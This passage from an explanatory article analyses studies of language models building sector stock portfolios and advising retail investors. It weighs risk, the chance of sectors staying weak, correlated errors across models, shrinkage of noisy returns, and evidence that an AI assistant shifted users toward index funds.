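| Communication Services, first | +1.6% | 0.62 | −0.6 points | Not weak |
| Consumer Discretionary, second | +2.9% | 0.77 | −0.7 points | Weak |
| Communication Services, second | +4.6% | 0.85 | −0.7 points | Weak |
| Consumer Staples, second | 0.0% | 0.86 | 0.0 points | Weak |
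| Utilities, second | +0.5% | 0.83 | −0.1 points | Weak |
| Energy, second | −11.8% | 1.32 | −3.8 points | Strong |

Low risk could have reduced the returns of the Consumer Discretionary and Communication Services portfolios by about 0.7 points in the second quarter, which may be enough to turn a narrow win into a loss. It can't explain the Consumer Staples result that quarter, because the index's average level was flat and extra risk would have earned nothing. Energy's strong result was already puzzling, and low risk should have left that portfolio almost four points behind its index. This finding is therefore not a good reason for an adviser to ask a model for riskier stocks.

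### The Utilities figures

In Utilities, the models' ratios ranged from 1.41 to 2.13 in the first quarter and from 0.55 to 1.56 in the second. The models' ranking nearly reversed between the two quarters, with a rank correlation of −0.93, compared with 0.90 in Financials. Voronina and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

The sector combines regulated utilities with power producers such as Vistra and Constellation Energy, whose shares are far more volatile. Large holdings in the power producers could explain the high ratios in the first quarter, but probably not those in the second. The same shares would have had to become much less volatile than the rest of the sector in a quarter that included the April crash.

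Another possibility is that one of the two tables has its fractions reversed. If the second-quarter ratios are the index's volatility divided by the portfolio's, inverting them would correct the error. This also restores the models' order and brings seven of the twelve ratios within 16% of their first-quarter values. Grok 3's, for example, becomes 1.81, compared with 2.13 in the first quarter. But the other five still don't fit. Claude Sonnet 4's would fall from 1.53 to 0.64, so a reversed fraction is at best part of the explanation.

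The error, if there is one, affects the volatility finding. Inverting the fractions would give Utilities the highest average ratio of any sector in the second quarter instead of the second lowest, which would count against the theory. Recalculating the ratios from daily prices would show whether there is an error.

### Whether a weak sector stays weak

Consumer Staples was weak twice, which might suggest that language models have a lasting problem with food and household goods companies. To see how much this repetition means, suppose that the two weak sectors of the first quarter had no bearing on the four of the second. There are $\binom{11}{4} = 330$ ways to choose four sectors out of eleven. To avoid both of the earlier weak sectors, all four must come from the other nine:

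$$P(\text{no overlap}) = \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{11}{4}} = \frac{126}{330} = 38\%$$

At least one sector would therefore be weak in both quarters 62% of the time by chance alone.

The two quarters could not have shown persistence at the 5% significance level, whichever four sectors had been weak. If Industrials had been weak again too, the overlap would have been complete, but a complete overlap happens by chance in 36 of the 330 possible sets of four sectors, or 11%.

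The results for the strong sectors are no more persuasive. In three of the eleven sectors, every model had at least one portfolio that beat the index in each of the two quarters. If each sector had an even chance of this each quarter, we would expect about three to do it in both. The true chance may be higher or lower, but finding three consistently strong sectors isn't surprising in itself.

A sector would have to be weak for about five quarters in a row before the pattern was unlikely to be chance. Six of the 22 results were weak, or 27%. At that rate, a given sector would be weak four quarters in a row about 0.55% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the eleven sectors would be is about 6%. For five quarters, that chance falls below 2%. Consumer Staples would need three more weak quarters to reach five, and enough time has passed since June 2025 to check. The calculation assumes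 that quarters are independent, so a long period in which the largest companies kept outperforming could still produce a false pattern.

### What an average success rate hides

A model that beats the index in seven of eleven sectors has a success rate of 64%. For someone who uses it in only one sector, that average is misleading if the model's results differ between sectors for lasting reasons, while the sector's own record is misleading if they differ by chance. With only two quarters of data, an adviser can't tell which is true.

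The average is also less useful when a model can choose among sectors, because the model may favour some sectors for reasons unrelated to the companies in them. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested several models for such preferences and found that they differed widely in which sectors they favoured and how strongly. No sector was every model's favourite. The paper advises investors to account for these preferences when they use a model to build a portfolio.

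*The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) found a similar lean within a single model. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3,575 company filings from all eleven sectors while playing nine roles, such as risk manager or momentum investor. It gave Energy the lowest average score in eight of the nine roles and tended to score Real Estate highest. As a risk manager, it gave Energy filings an average of −0.355, compared with −0.303 across all sectors.

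Part of this could be justified, since the filings may have contained worse news about oil companies than about property companies. A model can also choose well within a sector it rates poorly. Energy was among the strongest sectors in the 2025 study, which included DeepSeek-V3, an earlier version of the same model. The study's prompts required a full portfolio for every sector, so a negative view of Energy could not reduce the amount invested there. If the model were choosing from the whole market, that view could lead it to invest less in Energy, and the user might never notice.

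### Twelve models that agree

Treating the models as twelve independent analysts can be misleading when nearly all of them do well in a sector. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) measured how misleading, using daily calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made from February to November 2026 on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them technology companies. Zhang counted a Buy as correct if the stock rose over roughly the next month, and a Sell if it fell.

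When all three models made a call on the same stock, 97.0% of the cases in calm markets were unanimous Buys. After the market had fallen over the previous month, the figure was still 95.6%. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96. By the formula for effective sample size, three such models are worth

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.96} = 1.03$$

independent ones.

A majority vote is supposed to be more accurate than a single voter. If each of three independent models is right 60% of the time, at least two of them will be right with probability

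$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 65\%$$

In Zhang's data, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, so asking three models instead of one gained almost nothing.

The correlation arises because three models that all output Buy are either all right or all wrong, whatever their reasons. Zhang also left out days when a model output Hold, which it might well do when its prediction is uncertain, so the models probably disagreed more than these figures suggest. Even so, a user learns little more from three Buys than from one.

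The problem probably extends beyond these three models. Zhang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 300 language models, most of all among the larger and more accurate ones. A better model from another company may therefore not provide much of a second opinion.

Disagreement between the models wasn't clearly useful either. One trading policy in Zhang's study bought on a combined signal from the three models and sold whenever DeepSeek's signal was Sell. Its exits were not significantly better than random exits on the same dates, even though Zhang had developed the policy on the data used to test it, which should have made its results look better.

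An adviser who wants real confirmation needs information that doesn't come from a language model, such as results from a later period or a company's accounts.

### Shrinking a sector's result towards zero

In an invented example, an adviser has one quarter of results, in which a model's Energy portfolio beat its index by 4 percentage points. The usual statistical method for estimating next quarter's margin is to shrink this result towards the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is.

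The model's excess returns in the eleven sectors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Each portfolio has a tracking error of 5% a year, or 2.5 points a quarter, so that is how much luck alone would spread the results. Variances add, which leaves

$$\tau^2 = 2.6^2 - 2.5^2 = 0.51$$

for the variance of the true differences between sectors. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.7 points. With $s^2 = 2.5^2$ for the noise and $x$ for the observed result, the best estimate of the true lead is

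$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, x = \frac{0.51}{6.76} \times 4 = 0.3 \text{ points}$$

If the model trailed by 4 points in a sector, its estimated true deficit there is 0.3 points. The adviser began with a gap of 8 points between the two sectors and should now expect a gap of 0.6 points. Even in Energy, the probability that the model's true lead is above zero is only about 67%, assuming normal distributions.

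More data weakens the shrinkage. If Energy's lead had averaged 4 points over four quarters, the noise variance would be a quarter as large, and the estimate would rise to about 1 point.

The estimate of $\tau^2$ is uncertain because eleven sectors are too few to measure a variance well. The observed variance, 6.76, has a standard error of about 3. If the observed variance were one standard error higher, the estimate for Energy after a single quarter would be 1.4 points instead of 0.3. If it were one standard error lower, the results would vary less than luck alone predicts, and the estimate would be zero. In all three cases, the adviser should expect much less than 4 points.

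The expected gain also has to exceed the cost of acting on it. A gain of 0.3 points a quarter may not justify replacing a low-fee sector fund with 20 individual stocks, particularly for a client who would pay tax on the sale. Poor results in a sector deserve the same scepticism as good ones. Dropping the model for Consumer Staples but keeping it for Energy would mean acting on a difference that is mostly noise.

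### What investors do with an AI assistant

An assistant can be useful even if its stock picks are no better than average. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link the customers' questions and the assistant's answers to the trades the customers then made.

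Because customers began using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare how each new user's behaviour changed with how behaviour changed over the same months among customers who hadn't started. Using the assistant raised the share of index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, explains in *Your Portfolio on AI* that this figure refers to new purchases and is about 23% of the earlier average, which implies that index funds had made up about a third of new purchases.

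Baldinger also estimated the return that investors give up, at a given level of risk, by not diversifying. This loss fell by 0.43 percentage points a year on average and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. These are expected returns from a risk model, not money already earned, but the gain doesn't depend on predicting which stocks will do well.

The assistant often suggested funds to people who had not asked about them. According to Gupta, 3.5% of the questions were about buying a fund, but 18% of the answers recommended one. Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase, although some might have made the same purchase anyway.

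People who choose to use an assistant may already be planning to change how they invest, but two findings make this less likely to explain the result. First, new users' purchases weren't drifting towards index funds before they started using the assistant. Second, the platform made a temporary change that resembled an experiment. In December 2025 it revised the standing instructions that the models receive with every question, to encourage them to name specific investments, and it reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount. This evidence isn't conclusive by itself, because the change affected everyone and came at the turn of the year, when many people adjust their investments for tax reasons.

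*AI Financial Advice* reached a similar result by simulation. The researchers had a representative sample of people write requests for advice on spending and investing, gave them to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen over a lifetime if people followed the answers. More people would own diversified stock funds, and they would hold fewer stocks as they aged and keep larger emergency savings.

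The sector study's prompts asked for 20 stocks, so a model could not reply that a sector fund would probably do just as well. A model that picks mediocre stocks when prompted this way might still give sensible advice to someone who asks an open question about their savings.

Advice to buy funds can also be too uniform. Gupta reports that 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for one Vanguard fund, VTI, which tracks the whole US stock market, and worries about what happens if models give everyone the same advice. The consequences depend on what the models recommend. People who all buy VTI spread their money across thousands of companies, roughly in proportion to company size. If they all bought the same 20 utilities instead, they would push up those share prices and lose money together if the choice was wrong.
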